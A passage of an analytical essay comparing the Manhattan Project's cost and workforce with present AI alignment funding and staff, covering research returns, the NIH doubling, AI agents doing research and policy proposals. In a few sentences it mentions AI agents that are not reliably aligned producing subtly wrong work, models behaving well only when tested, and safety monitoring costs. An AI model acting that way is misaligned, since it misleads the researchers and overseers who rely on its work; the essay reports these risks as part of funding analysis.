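| Whole project, CPI | Four years | 34.6 ÷ 1.0 = 35 | 34.6 ÷ 5.6 = 6.2 | 34.6 ÷ 15.2 = 2.3 |
| Whole project, GDP share | Four years | 259 ÷ 1.0 = 259 | 259 ÷ 5.6 = 46 | 259 ÷ 15.2 = 17 |
| Peak year, GDP deflator | One year | 13.3 ÷ 0.25 = 53 | 13.3 ÷ 1.4 = 9.5 | 13.3 ÷ 3.8 = 3.5 |
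| Peak year, GDP share | One year | 122 ÷ 0.25 = 488 | 122 ÷ 1.4 = 87 | 122 ÷ 3.8 = 32 |
| Research portion, GDP deflator | Four years | 2.1 ÷ 1.0 = 2.1 | 2.1 ÷ 5.6 = 0.38 | 2.1 ÷ 15.2 = 0.14 |
| Research portion, CPI | Four years | 2.6 ÷ 1.0 = 2.6 | 2.6 ÷ 5.6 = 0.46 | 2.6 ÷ 15.2 = 0.17 |
| Research portion, GDP share | Four years | 19.7 ÷ 1.0 = 20 | 19.7 ÷ 5.6 = 3.5 | 19.7 ÷ 15.2 = 1.3 |

Berg and Ho's figure of $122 billion for the peak year is slightly low. Stan Norris copied out the monthly record from Hewlett and Anderson's history in a comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), and its entries for 1944 add up to $939 million. The same share of today's GDP would be about $129 billion, which would raise the ratios in that row by 6%.

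The whole Manhattan Project is still larger than alignment in every column, and by the most as a share of GDP. The project used 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, while one year of alignment spending equals between 0.0008% and 0.012% of American GDP, even counting money from other countries.

In constant dollars, alignment spending exceeds the research portion of Manhattan Project spending if it is above $525 million a year, a quarter of $2.1 billion. Philanthropies and governments together spend between $155 million and $552 million, so they would reach that level only at the very top of their range. Whether alignment spending is larger therefore depends almost entirely on what companies spend. If the middle estimate is roughly right, companies alone spend nearly twice the break-even amount.

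If a tenth of the money for K-25, Y-12 and Hanford also paid for research, the break-even level would rise to about $1.0 billion a year. The middle estimate would still exceed it, though by much less. Measured by GDP share, the break-even level is $4.9 billion a year, above even the high estimate.

Multiplying the 2026 rate by four also overstates what the alignment field has actually spent, because it was much smaller in 2023. If spending doubled every year, the four years from 2023 to 2026 would add up to 1.9 times the 2026 amount:

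1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 ≈ 1.9

If spending instead grew fourfold each year, as Anthropic's computing costs have, the four-year total would be only 1.3 times the 2026 amount. On the middle estimate, the field would have spent between $1.9 billion and $2.6 billion, about the same as the $2.1 billion for the Manhattan Project's research portion. The whole project would have cost 10 to 15 times as much as the field spent, instead of 5 times.

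The Manhattan Project's spending also grew quickly, from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943, by Norris's figures, before peaking in 1944. Actual totals are the right measure of how much each effort has spent so far. The table's version, which uses the 2026 rate, is better for comparing the scale of current work with that of the wartime project.

### Mismatched pairs

Much larger ratios are easy to produce, as are much smaller ones.

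| Pair | Division | Ratio | What doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project by GDP share, and the low estimate of philanthropic alignment commitments in 2025 | $259 billion ÷ $0.069 billion | 3,750 | Four years against one; every cost of the bomb against one type of funder |
| Whole project by CPI, from a cost of $2 billion, and the same commitments | $37.3 billion ÷ $0.069 billion | 540 | The same |
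| Peak year by GDP share, and all philanthropic AI safety commitments in 2025 | $122 billion ÷ $0.566 billion | 216 | Companies and governments missing; work outside alignment included |
| Whole project in then-year dollars, and expected AI safety commitments in 2026 | $1.89 billion ÷ $1.85 billion | 1.0 | 1940s prices against today's; four years against one; work outside alignment included |

The ratio of 3,750 and the table's middle result of 4.9 start from the same project. Switching from the deflator to GDP share raises 4.9 to 46. Dividing by one year of alignment spending instead of four raises it to 185. Counting only the narrowest estimate of philanthropic grants, and leaving out companies and governments, multiplies it by 20.

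Using GDP share is not a mistake in itself, but the other two steps are if someone presents the ratio as the gap between spending on the bomb and spending on alignment research. The most common mistake is probably comparing the Manhattan Project's cumulative total with one year's alignment grants, since the project's best-known cost is a total and funders report by year.

The last pair instead understates the gap. Someone who compared the famous "$2 billion" with the $1.85 billion that philanthropies may commit in 2026 could conclude that AI safety already has funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Adjusting the wartime total for inflation would by itself raise the ratio from about 1 to about 15.

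### Counting people

Wellerstein found the project's staff numbers in a once-secret postwar report on personnel. Contractor employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the project got going. The often-quoted figure of nearly 130,000 may include people not on contractors' payrolls, such as soldiers.

Far more people than that worked on the bomb at some point, because turnover was high. Construction crews lost an average of 20% of their workers each month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. At 17%, a site with 1,000 jobs has to hire about 2,000 people a year to stay the same size. Contractors hired around 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein subtracts those who joined after August 1945, gets about 485,000, and suggests half a million as a fair round figure for the war. This is a count of hires, so it may include some people more than once.

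Los Alamos barely shows up on the report's employment graph. Wellerstein estimates that it had a couple of thousand people at most, or under 2% of the peak workforce.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs working on AI safety. The Manhattan Project employed about 114 times that total at its peak, but the staff of Los Alamos was only about three times as large as AI safety's technical staff.

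Both groups include people who are not researchers in the relevant field. Los Alamos employed machinists, technicians and clerks, and its headcount leaves out scientists who worked on the bomb at universities. The 600 technical FTEs include 100 at three organizations that the post classes under evaluations, 21 at AI security groups and 5 at a forecasting group. Excluding them leaves about 480, which is slightly too low because some evaluations test for deception and belong to alignment.

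The post misses people partly because its author used an AI research tool to look for AI safety organizations. A reader pointed out that this overlooks researchers who do the same work full-time at places that don't call themselves AI safety organizations, and that the post left out many Chinese groups.

The largest omissions are probably at the companies. Olson (2026) made a newer count in March for a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that roughly 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 post counted 15 technical staff, and two or three were at xAI.

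OpenAI did not necessarily hire 185 alignment researchers in between, because Olson's count doesn't define a safety role and may include people who moderate content or work on policy. Replacing the 85 people the 2025 count lists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with all 373 would bring the technical total to about 890. Los Alamos would then be a little over twice as large.

The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* cites a much higher estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including those at leading companies and universities. That is plausible for a broad definition of AI risk, but it can't be used as a count of alignment researchers without a breakdown by type of work.

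The field has grown slowly by wartime standards. An earlier edition of the 2025 post counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022. The 2025 post's fitted curve for technical staff rises 21% a year, which would give about 730 in 2026.

### Spending per person

Annual spending per person is another way to compare the two, but it is rough, especially for alignment, where the staff numbers outside the companies are from 2025 and the spending is from 2026. The staff numbers below, which correspond to the low, middle and high spending estimates, are 514 people outside the four companies plus 90, 252 or 450 inside them. Olson's figure of 373 for staff inside the companies is between the middle and high numbers, although it covers xAI instead of Meta.

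| Group | Money per year, 2025 or 2026 dollars | People | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Manhattan Project, 1944 | $13.3 billion | 125,310 | $106,000 |
| Los Alamos, average year | $0.39 billion | 2,000 | $195,000 |
| Alignment, low | $0.25 billion | 604 | $414,000 |
| Alignment, middle | $1.4 billion | 766 | $1.8 million |
| Alignment, high | $3.8 billion | 964 | $3.9 million |

The Los Alamos row is based on $74.1 million, converted with the deflator and spread over the two and three-quarter years from spring 1943 to the end of 1945. The per-person figures in both Manhattan Project rows are somewhat too low because they use the workforce at or near its peak.

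Alignment researchers cost more partly because American output per person has risen almost fourfold since 1944. If a laboratory today spent the same multiple of average income on each person as Los Alamos did, it would spend about $760,000 a year per person, well above the low estimate for alignment.

Computing and stock account for most of the remaining difference. Company computing makes up nearly $1 million of the $1.8 million per person in the middle estimate. Without it, alignment costs about $790,000 per person, close to the income-adjusted figure for Los Alamos. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because the comparison relies on many guesses. The Los Alamos figure also includes buildings and equipment.

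The whole project spent only $106,000 per worker, even with the factories included, because it employed so many construction and plant workers. They lower the average regardless of how much each scientist cost. The table doesn't show that the Manhattan Project was cheap or that alignment researchers have every resource they need.

### Is computing power alignment's counterpart to the plants?

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on uranium and plutonium plants, and Anthropic similarly spends more on computing than on anything else. The plants needed a great deal of electricity, as computing does. Los Alamos could not have built a bomb without the plants' output, and researchers can't test whether an alignment method works on a large model unless someone has trained one.

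A chip running an alignment experiment produces evidence about how a model behaves, so it is more like laboratory equipment than like K-25 and Y-12, which enriched the uranium that went into a bomb. The research portion of Manhattan Project spending already includes such equipment, since half of the spending listed for Los Alamos was on plant.

AI companies can also move chips from one use to another, whereas the Manhattan Project could not have turned part of K-25 over to Los Alamos when bomb design fell behind. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra computing for safety can come from either of the other two. Larsen and Dean propose such a shift. Their second hypothetical example cuts capability research from 64% of computing to 19% and raises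 other research from 4% to 11%.

Still, anyone who counts computing as plant should subtract it from alignment spending before comparing that spending with the Manhattan Project's research portion. Subtracting it from the companies' totals leaves $0.20 billion a year in the low estimate, $0.61 billion in the middle one and $1.27 billion in the high one. Grants to nonprofits also pay for some computing, but there is no good basis for separating it.

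| Research portion, GDP deflator, against four years | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company computing counted as research | 2.1 ÷ 1.0 = 2.1 | 2.1 ÷ 5.6 = 0.38 | 2.1 ÷ 15.2 = 0.14 |
| Company computing counted as plant | 2.1 ÷ 0.8 = 2.6 | 2.1 ÷ 2.4 = 0.87 | 2.1 ÷ 5.1 = 0.41 |

On this assumption, the two research efforts are nearly equal in the middle estimate. Alignment is still ahead in the high estimate, but by a factor of two and a half instead of seven.

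A broader version of the analogy would count all the computing that trains and runs AI models as plant, and compare it with the whole Manhattan Project. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone would spend $27.4 billion on computing in about eight months. This comparison is reasonable for AI development as an industrial program, but it is almost no help in judging alignment funding, because most of the computing goes to building more capable models or serving customers. The closest counterparts to the Los Alamos scientists would be the people designing new models, and alignment would be only one part of the work.

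The technology industry's total capital spending would overstate even the amount spent on AI development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably used less than half.

Safety monitoring may be the closest thing to a running plant, since it uses computing for as long as a company's models are at work. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, monitoring $1 billion of computing would cost another $200 million, nearly as much as the low estimate for the entire alignment field. The alignment totals here exclude monitoring because it is a routine running cost, but a company that included it could report a far larger safety budget without doing any more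 research.

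## Does a larger budget buy more research?

A larger budget usually buys more research, but rarely in proportion. When a field's funding doubles quickly, some of the new money raises existing researchers' pay, and some pays for newcomers who have nobody experienced to guide them. AI systems that do research may reduce this problem, because a funder can buy more of their work without waiting years for people to train.

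A larger budget can pay more salaries, but only people with the right training can do the work. New researchers need someone experienced to help them choose problems and catch mistakes. They also need equipment, which in alignment mostly means computing power, and questions that someone could answer with the available methods. The need for such questions limits alignment more than it limited the Manhattan Project, because physicists understood fission better in 1942 than anyone understands alignment now.

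A shortage at one step limits the effect of spending at the others. A laboratory with funds for ten researchers and only four qualified applicants will either hire four or pay extra to recruit six more from other employers.

### Converting a budget into researchers

Economists estimate how much research effort a budget can pay for by dividing it by what skilled people earn:

effective researchers = research spending ÷ yearly pay of a skilled worker

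*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research by the number of skilled people the whole budget could have hired at the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This differs from a headcount because laboratories also buy equipment and materials. A researcher who earns twice the average counts as two, so if a field hires its most talented people first, later, lower-paid recruits count for less.

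Suppose a field spends $20 million a year on 100 researchers at $200,000 each. Funders double the budget to $40 million, and competition for staff pushes pay up by half, to $300,000:

before: $20 million ÷ $200,000 = 100 effective researchers

after: $40 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 133 effective researchers

Spending has doubled, but research effort has risen by only 33%. Half of the extra $20 million raises the pay of the original 100 people, and the other half hires 33 more. In effect, each additional researcher costs $600,000, three times the old salary.

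Results may grow even less than effort, since some of the new researchers will duplicate each other's work. Economists sometimes allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1, but they have not agreed on its value. With a power of 3/4, which Bloom and colleagues tried as a check on their main results, 33% more researchers produce 24% more research (1.33^0.75 ≈ 1.24). Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to matter more when a field grows suddenly than when it grows gradually.

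"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" concludes that each researcher now contributes less to progress than in the past. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Most of the paper's estimates fell between 8 and 26 times, depending on which companies' spending was counted, and the journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) kept 18 as the main figure. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without speeding up productivity growth.

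Unlike those mature fields, alignment is young and has no measure of output as clear as a transistor count, so nobody can calculate whether its researchers are becoming more or less productive.

Dividing spending by pay also changes the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Bloom and colleagues say that GDP per person can be used in place of skilled pay and gave them similar results. GDP per person rose about 56-fold, from about $1,600 in 1944 to $90,500 in 2025. Scaling up the $143.7 million for Los Alamos and for research and development by the same factor gives about $8.1 billion, compared with $2.1 billion using the GDP deflator.

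| Research portion against four years of alignment at the 2026 rate | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator | 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GDP per person | 8.1 | 1.4 | 0.53 |

On the middle estimate, alignment funding has more purchasing power than the research portion of the Manhattan Project's budget had, but it pays for less research effort because people's time has become much more expensive relative to goods since 1944. AI researchers' pay has probably risen faster than average income, which would put alignment further behind unless their high pay reflects unusual ability.

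### When the money goes into pay

How much pay rises depends on how quickly new people can enter a field. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) studied this for US government-funded research, using scientists' and engineers' wages from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. He found that a significant part of any increase in government funding went into higher wages, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists rises only slightly when pay does.

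The raises were largest in occupations tied to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article that discusses the study, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get them. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore wages. A program estimated this way to produce $130 million to $150 million worth of research could actually produce $100 million worth.

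Employers who receive no government money also pay more. A computer manufacturer that wants to keep its electrical engineers has to match what federally funded laboratories offer, so its research budget buys less. In alignment, AI companies probably push up salaries at nonprofits and universities more than the reverse, because the companies spend the most and pay the most. If a foundation increases its grants by 20% in a year when competition from companies raises salaries by 20%, it pays for no additional research.

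New researchers may be easier to find for alignment than they were for physics in Goolsbee's data, because many people in the much larger field of machine learning already have most of the skills. But AI companies recruit from the same field to build more capable models. The Manhattan Project avoided some of this competition because the Army could assign technically trained soldiers to it at military pay.

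### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic research in biology, between 1998 and 2003. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) looked at what happened during this rapid increase and after it stopped.

NIH spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year. The increase was 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, or 66% after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research, which rose faster. Most scientists believed that the money had significantly sped up discovery, but Freeman and Van Reenen had trouble finding clear evidence of this. American laboratories' output of biomedical papers grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the country's basic research budget, but their share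 of American scientific articles did not rise.

Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning a grant led to only slightly more publications, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. This result may understate the effect of grants, because some scientists who missed out probably found money elsewhere.

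This evidence doesn't show that the doubling failed, because counts of papers don't measure their quality and nobody knows what would have happened without the money. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude, more narrowly, that NIH probably got less science for its money than it would have from a slower increase.

The increase also changed who did the work. The number of postdocs rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who hold the grants and run the laboratories, barely changed. Postdocs have a PhD but usually no permanent post. A laboratory can hire one within months, but a university needs years to create a new senior position.

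The budget then grew by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and not at all in the next two years. By 2007 it was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer prices, and 10.9% below using the biomedical index. The table shows the effect on the R01, the standard grant for individual scientists, and its equivalents.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
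| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, previously funded scientists | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than in 1998, despite having nearly twice the budget. Applications had risen by more than 40%, partly because the budget increase had brought more people into the field and partly because scientists applied more often as their chances fell.

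The end of a surge is hard on young researchers because the field suddenly needs far fewer newcomers. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If funders want 1,500 researchers within a year, the field must take in 550 people that year but only 75 the next. People who began training during the surge will find few openings when they finish. If the same growth were spread over ten years, the field would need between 100 and about 120 newcomers a year before dropping to the same 75.

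Rapid growth is also more expensive. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that setting up five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of setting up one. If the cost of this disruption rises with the square of the number of laboratories set up in a year, as many economic models assume, setting up five in one year costs 25 units, while setting up one a year for five years costs a total of 5. The Manhattan Project accepted such costs because it was racing to finish during the war, and it did not have to offer its workers careers afterward.

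Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing much faster than the NIH budget did. By Manifund's figures, commitments will more than triple between 2025 and 2026. Two- and three-year grants will spread out the spending, which should soften the effect. But more than half of the expected 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving. If it cut back sharply, many new alignment researchers could end up in the same position as the postdocs of 2004.

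### Supervision in alignment research

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what was holding back their organizations. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, mostly in technical AI safety. The main shortage in technical organizations was senior people who could supervise others. Each supervisor can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so this shortage limits growth "even when funding exists".

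Organizations respond by hiring very selectively. They have little time to train people, so they look for researchers who can already choose their own problems and work alone. They also trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with a candidate more than interviews or publications, because a bad hire takes up supervision time they can't spare. A talented newcomer without such a recommendation can therefore struggle to find a job, even though people in the field say it needs more researchers.

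In the earlier example, doubling the budget increased the field from 100 researchers to 133. If 20 of them are senior and each can supervise four others, the field can make good use of 100 people. The other 33 will have little guidance, and the extra $20 million may achieve very little until some of them gain enough experience to supervise others.

The interviews are useful evidence about how hiring works but weak evidence about the size of the shortage. MATS describes them as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it trains junior researchers and asks for donations to do so. The interviews took place before most of the large grants of 2026, so they may understate how much money is now unspent for lack of people who can use it.

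Staff numbers partly support the interviews. The technical workforce has been growing by about 21% a year, far more slowly than funding. Some larger organizations told MATS about a different obstacle. Internal headcount limits, which an outside donor can do little about, stopped them from hiring even when they clearly had room for more people.

Funders are also short of experienced people. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient argued in 2026 that the field was "extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers", the people who find and assess projects. With too few of them, money can go unspent even when capable researchers want it.

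### Where money still limits alignment research

Computing is the clearest case in which more money would help at once. A researcher who wants to know whether a method works on a large model has to run experiments on one, and a bigger budget pays for more experiments without any new staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes computing as a gating factor for progress and says it might matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. That claim is about OpenAI's research in general, and OpenAI has far more chips than any nonprofit. Alignment researchers outside the companies probably feel the limit sooner, and OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of it before the team closed.

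Money can also ease the shortage of supervisors. Many of the people best able to lead alignment research already work at AI companies, some of them on other things. A nonprofit that can come closer to matching their pay can hire some of them within months, while training a new supervisor takes years. Hiring them adds to alignment research if they were building products, but adds little if they were already on a company's alignment team.

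Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution pays for a new independent group and its computing, but the group began with researchers who already worked on alignment. The grant may still let them hire more people or take on work their former employers wouldn't support. Part of the money depends on hiring targets, so Coefficient may pay out less if the group can't hire enough people.

Some projects may also be small because researchers expect little money. Jake Mendel gives the example of a request for $10,000 of computing power that became a $1 million project, though one case can't show how common this is. The MATS interviews could easily miss such projects, since the questions were about hiring, not the experiments organizations might have run with more money.

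The field can be short of supervisors and money at the same time. Doubling every budget next year would probably produce much less than twice the research, but a grant to an experienced team waiting for computing time could still be very productive.

### Buying research from AI systems

All of this assumes that people do the research. AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little help, now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. If they can do alignment research, a company can buy more of it more directly, because it can start a thousand more agents in an afternoon.

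OpenAI's researchers have quickly increased their use of AI agents, according to the company's figures. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes a second OpenAI report from November. A fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

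AI for one researcher costs $600,000 a year at $2,400 a day for 250 working days, more than the roughly $500,000 Anthropic spends per employee, excluding stock. The same amount for each of the 514 technical AI safety staff outside the four largest companies would total about $308 million a year, roughly the middle estimate of all philanthropic spending on alignment in 2026. OpenAI can run its own models for less than list price, but nonprofits generally can't. Money could therefore limit alignment research more than it did when salaries were the main cost.

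The agents' success depends heavily on the task. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without anyone stepping in to help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

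OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth ten without them, so ten with agents are worth about 17.

That gives a rough way to compare buying AI with hiring. Ten researchers at $500,000 each cost $5 million a year, and AI for all of them adds $6 million. The same $11 million would hire 22 people at that salary, but only about 15 if pay rose by half. AI would be the better purchase if hiring pushed pay up by more than about a third. The break-even point could be quite different in practice, because the survey answer was hypothetical and came from people at a company that sells the agents.

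Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude itself rated how much AI contributed to them, so any bias in how it judges its own role would affect the result.

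AI that leads a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily speed up progress by a quarter. The best outside check on the speedup so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

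When researchers work faster, progress speeds up by a smaller proportion, because experiments still take computing power and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Economists find the same kind of diminishing returns when a field hires more researchers.

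AI systems also seem better at reproducing published research than at a research group's everyday work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees.

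None of these figures is specific to alignment research, where progress may be slower. An agent improving a model's math skills can check its work against a test score. Alignment researchers often lack a comparable test, because a model that behaves well when tested may behave differently elsewhere. Without such a test, someone has to judge whether the agent's result means anything.

The MATS interviewees said such judgment was scarce. They reported that experienced engineers notice when AI has designed a program badly and correct it, while junior engineers often accept the output and build on it until someone has to rewrite the whole thing. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". More agents may therefore mean more work for the same few senior people, at least until models can reliably check each other.

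Alignment research also carries a specific risk, because if the agents aren't reliably aligned themselves, some of their work could be wrong in ways that people don't notice. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, but it warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor and that safety work may not keep pace.

AI labor could also be in short supply, because it needs chips, and demand for chips still exceeds supply. If every company tries to buy more at once, some of the money will go to higher prices, just as some research grant money goes to higher wages. Alignment projects buy too few chips to raise prices much, but they would still have to pay the higher prices.

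The teams that make models more capable can buy the same AI labor as alignment teams, and they have much larger budgets. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the one week for which the company published a figure. If agents made that computing twice as productive for every team, alignment research would double, but so would the work on the more capable models that it has to keep up with.

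## What is the comparison used to argue?

People cite the Manhattan Project to support four conclusions: that the US government can afford a large AI safety program, that alignment deserves an effort on the same scale, that the United States should race to build more capable AI, and that AI companies spend too little on safety compared with everything else. The project's cost supports the first conclusion fairly well but the other three much less. Some people who draw those three don't use a figure.

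### Affording a government safety project

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond argued that the US government could afford such a project. He put the cost of the wartime project at $24 billion in present dollars and called that "pocket change for the US government", a sixth of what it had lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic.

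Hammond doesn't name his conversion, but it must be a price index. In 2023 dollars, the GDP deflator gives about $26 billion and the CPI about $33 billion, so he probably used the deflator. A price index suits the question of whether a government can pay for something, and the conclusion follows, since the sum is about a third of 1% of one year's federal spending. But the project was not a trivial expense in 1944, when it took about 1% of federal spending. Spending the same share of GDP today as the whole project took would cost $259 billion.

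Hammond did not propose spending $24 billion. He wanted several billion dollars for a project with five jobs:

- bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules
- build secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks
- make the companies work together on alignment research, and train and test risky models in secure facilities
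- let university researchers study the insides of large models
- train models for the government's own use

Companies could have continued low-risk work, which included nearly all commercial products. For models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, they would have had to disclose their plans confidentially and accept outside audits. They could have done the riskiest work only in the government's data centers, with officials watching.

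Much of the money would have gone to computing. Hammond wanted the government to train models more powerful than any company could justify commercially, so that researchers would see dangerous behavior years before such models became cheap enough to sell. He also wanted researchers to train some models to misbehave on purpose. He admitted that this work might create a superintelligent system by accident, but said he would rather find that out under controlled conditions.

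The companies' spending has since undercut part of this plan. Hammond gave $200 million as the upper estimate for training GPT-4, so $5 billion would have paid for 25 such runs. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so $5 billion would have covered between six and seven weeks of it. Most of that computing serves customers or runs smaller experiments, so a single training run costs far less than the total. Even so, a government with a few billion dollars could no longer expect to train models well ahead of the companies' models, and would probably need tens of billions.

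Another part of the plan is less dated. Hammond pointed out that companies weren't spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models that perform worse but are easier to understand. OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2, but only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of a neuron's behavior. Companies still have little commercial reason to build inefficient models for researchers to study, and a few billion dollars would still pay for many of them.

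Governments have since started some of what Hammond asked for, on a much smaller scale. The £27 million that UK AISI announced for 60 alignment projects is roughly 1% of "several billion dollars". In the United States, AI Forge's university grants cover control of future systems and defenses against deliberate attacks. NSF, which helps run the program, expects the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. The Genesis Mission includes secure government computing for training large models, which resembles two items on Hammond's list, but its purpose is scientific research. None of these programs can require a company to train its riskiest models in a government facility.

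Affordability alone has not persuaded Congress before. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, called for $32 billion in nondefense AI research and development by fiscal year 2026, which is more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's prices. Lawfare puts actual spending at about a tenth of the recommended amount.

### Calls for an effort on the same scale

In May 2023 a sociologist and statistician argued in Salon that governments should fund an international project "even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. The writer called it the San Francisco Project, after the center of the AI industry. The writer thought the size of the possible profits made it politically infeasible to slow AI research, and wanted governments to speed up safety research instead.

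The essay sets no budget, so there is no conversion to check. "More ambitious" could mean more than $27 billion or more than $259 billion, or it might not refer to money at all. The essay suggests three forms for the project. A single secure facility with its own computers could cost billions of dollars a year, while grants to university laboratories could cost almost any amount. Cash prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment, would cost nothing until somebody won. That $1 billion is the only sum in the essay, about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's prices. Judges would also need to be able to recognize a solution, and there is no agreed test for one.

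Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, made a similar appeal in *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time of President Trump's return to office. He wanted a Manhattan Project for alignment with "massively increased funding" for neglected approaches, but named no amount either. The Salon essay warned that such a project must stick to safety or it would help make AI more dangerous, an objection that critics raise against state alignment programs in general. Rosenblatt, by contrast, argued that the best alignment research also makes AI more capable, and he saw this as an advantage.

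Rosenblatt's strongest parallel with the Manhattan Project is in strategy rather than cost. He wanted to fund several unconventional lines of research at once, much as Groves's planners did with their three major plants. But Groves could tell whether a plant worked by measuring the uranium or plutonium it produced. Someone funding ten approaches to alignment would find it harder to tell which had succeeded.

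Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the falling productivity of research, has made the clearest recent call for a specific level of spending. His modeling suggests that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risks of AI, and more than 20% in some scenarios (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). One percent of GDP is about two and a half times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, and $310 billion is more than 200 times the middle estimate of alignment spending. However, Jones's figure covers all work to reduce AI risk, not just alignment.

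*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* derives Jones's budget from a cost-benefit argument based on the value of the lives at risk, not from the Manhattan Project. The two essays that invoke the Manhattan Project do not set a budget.

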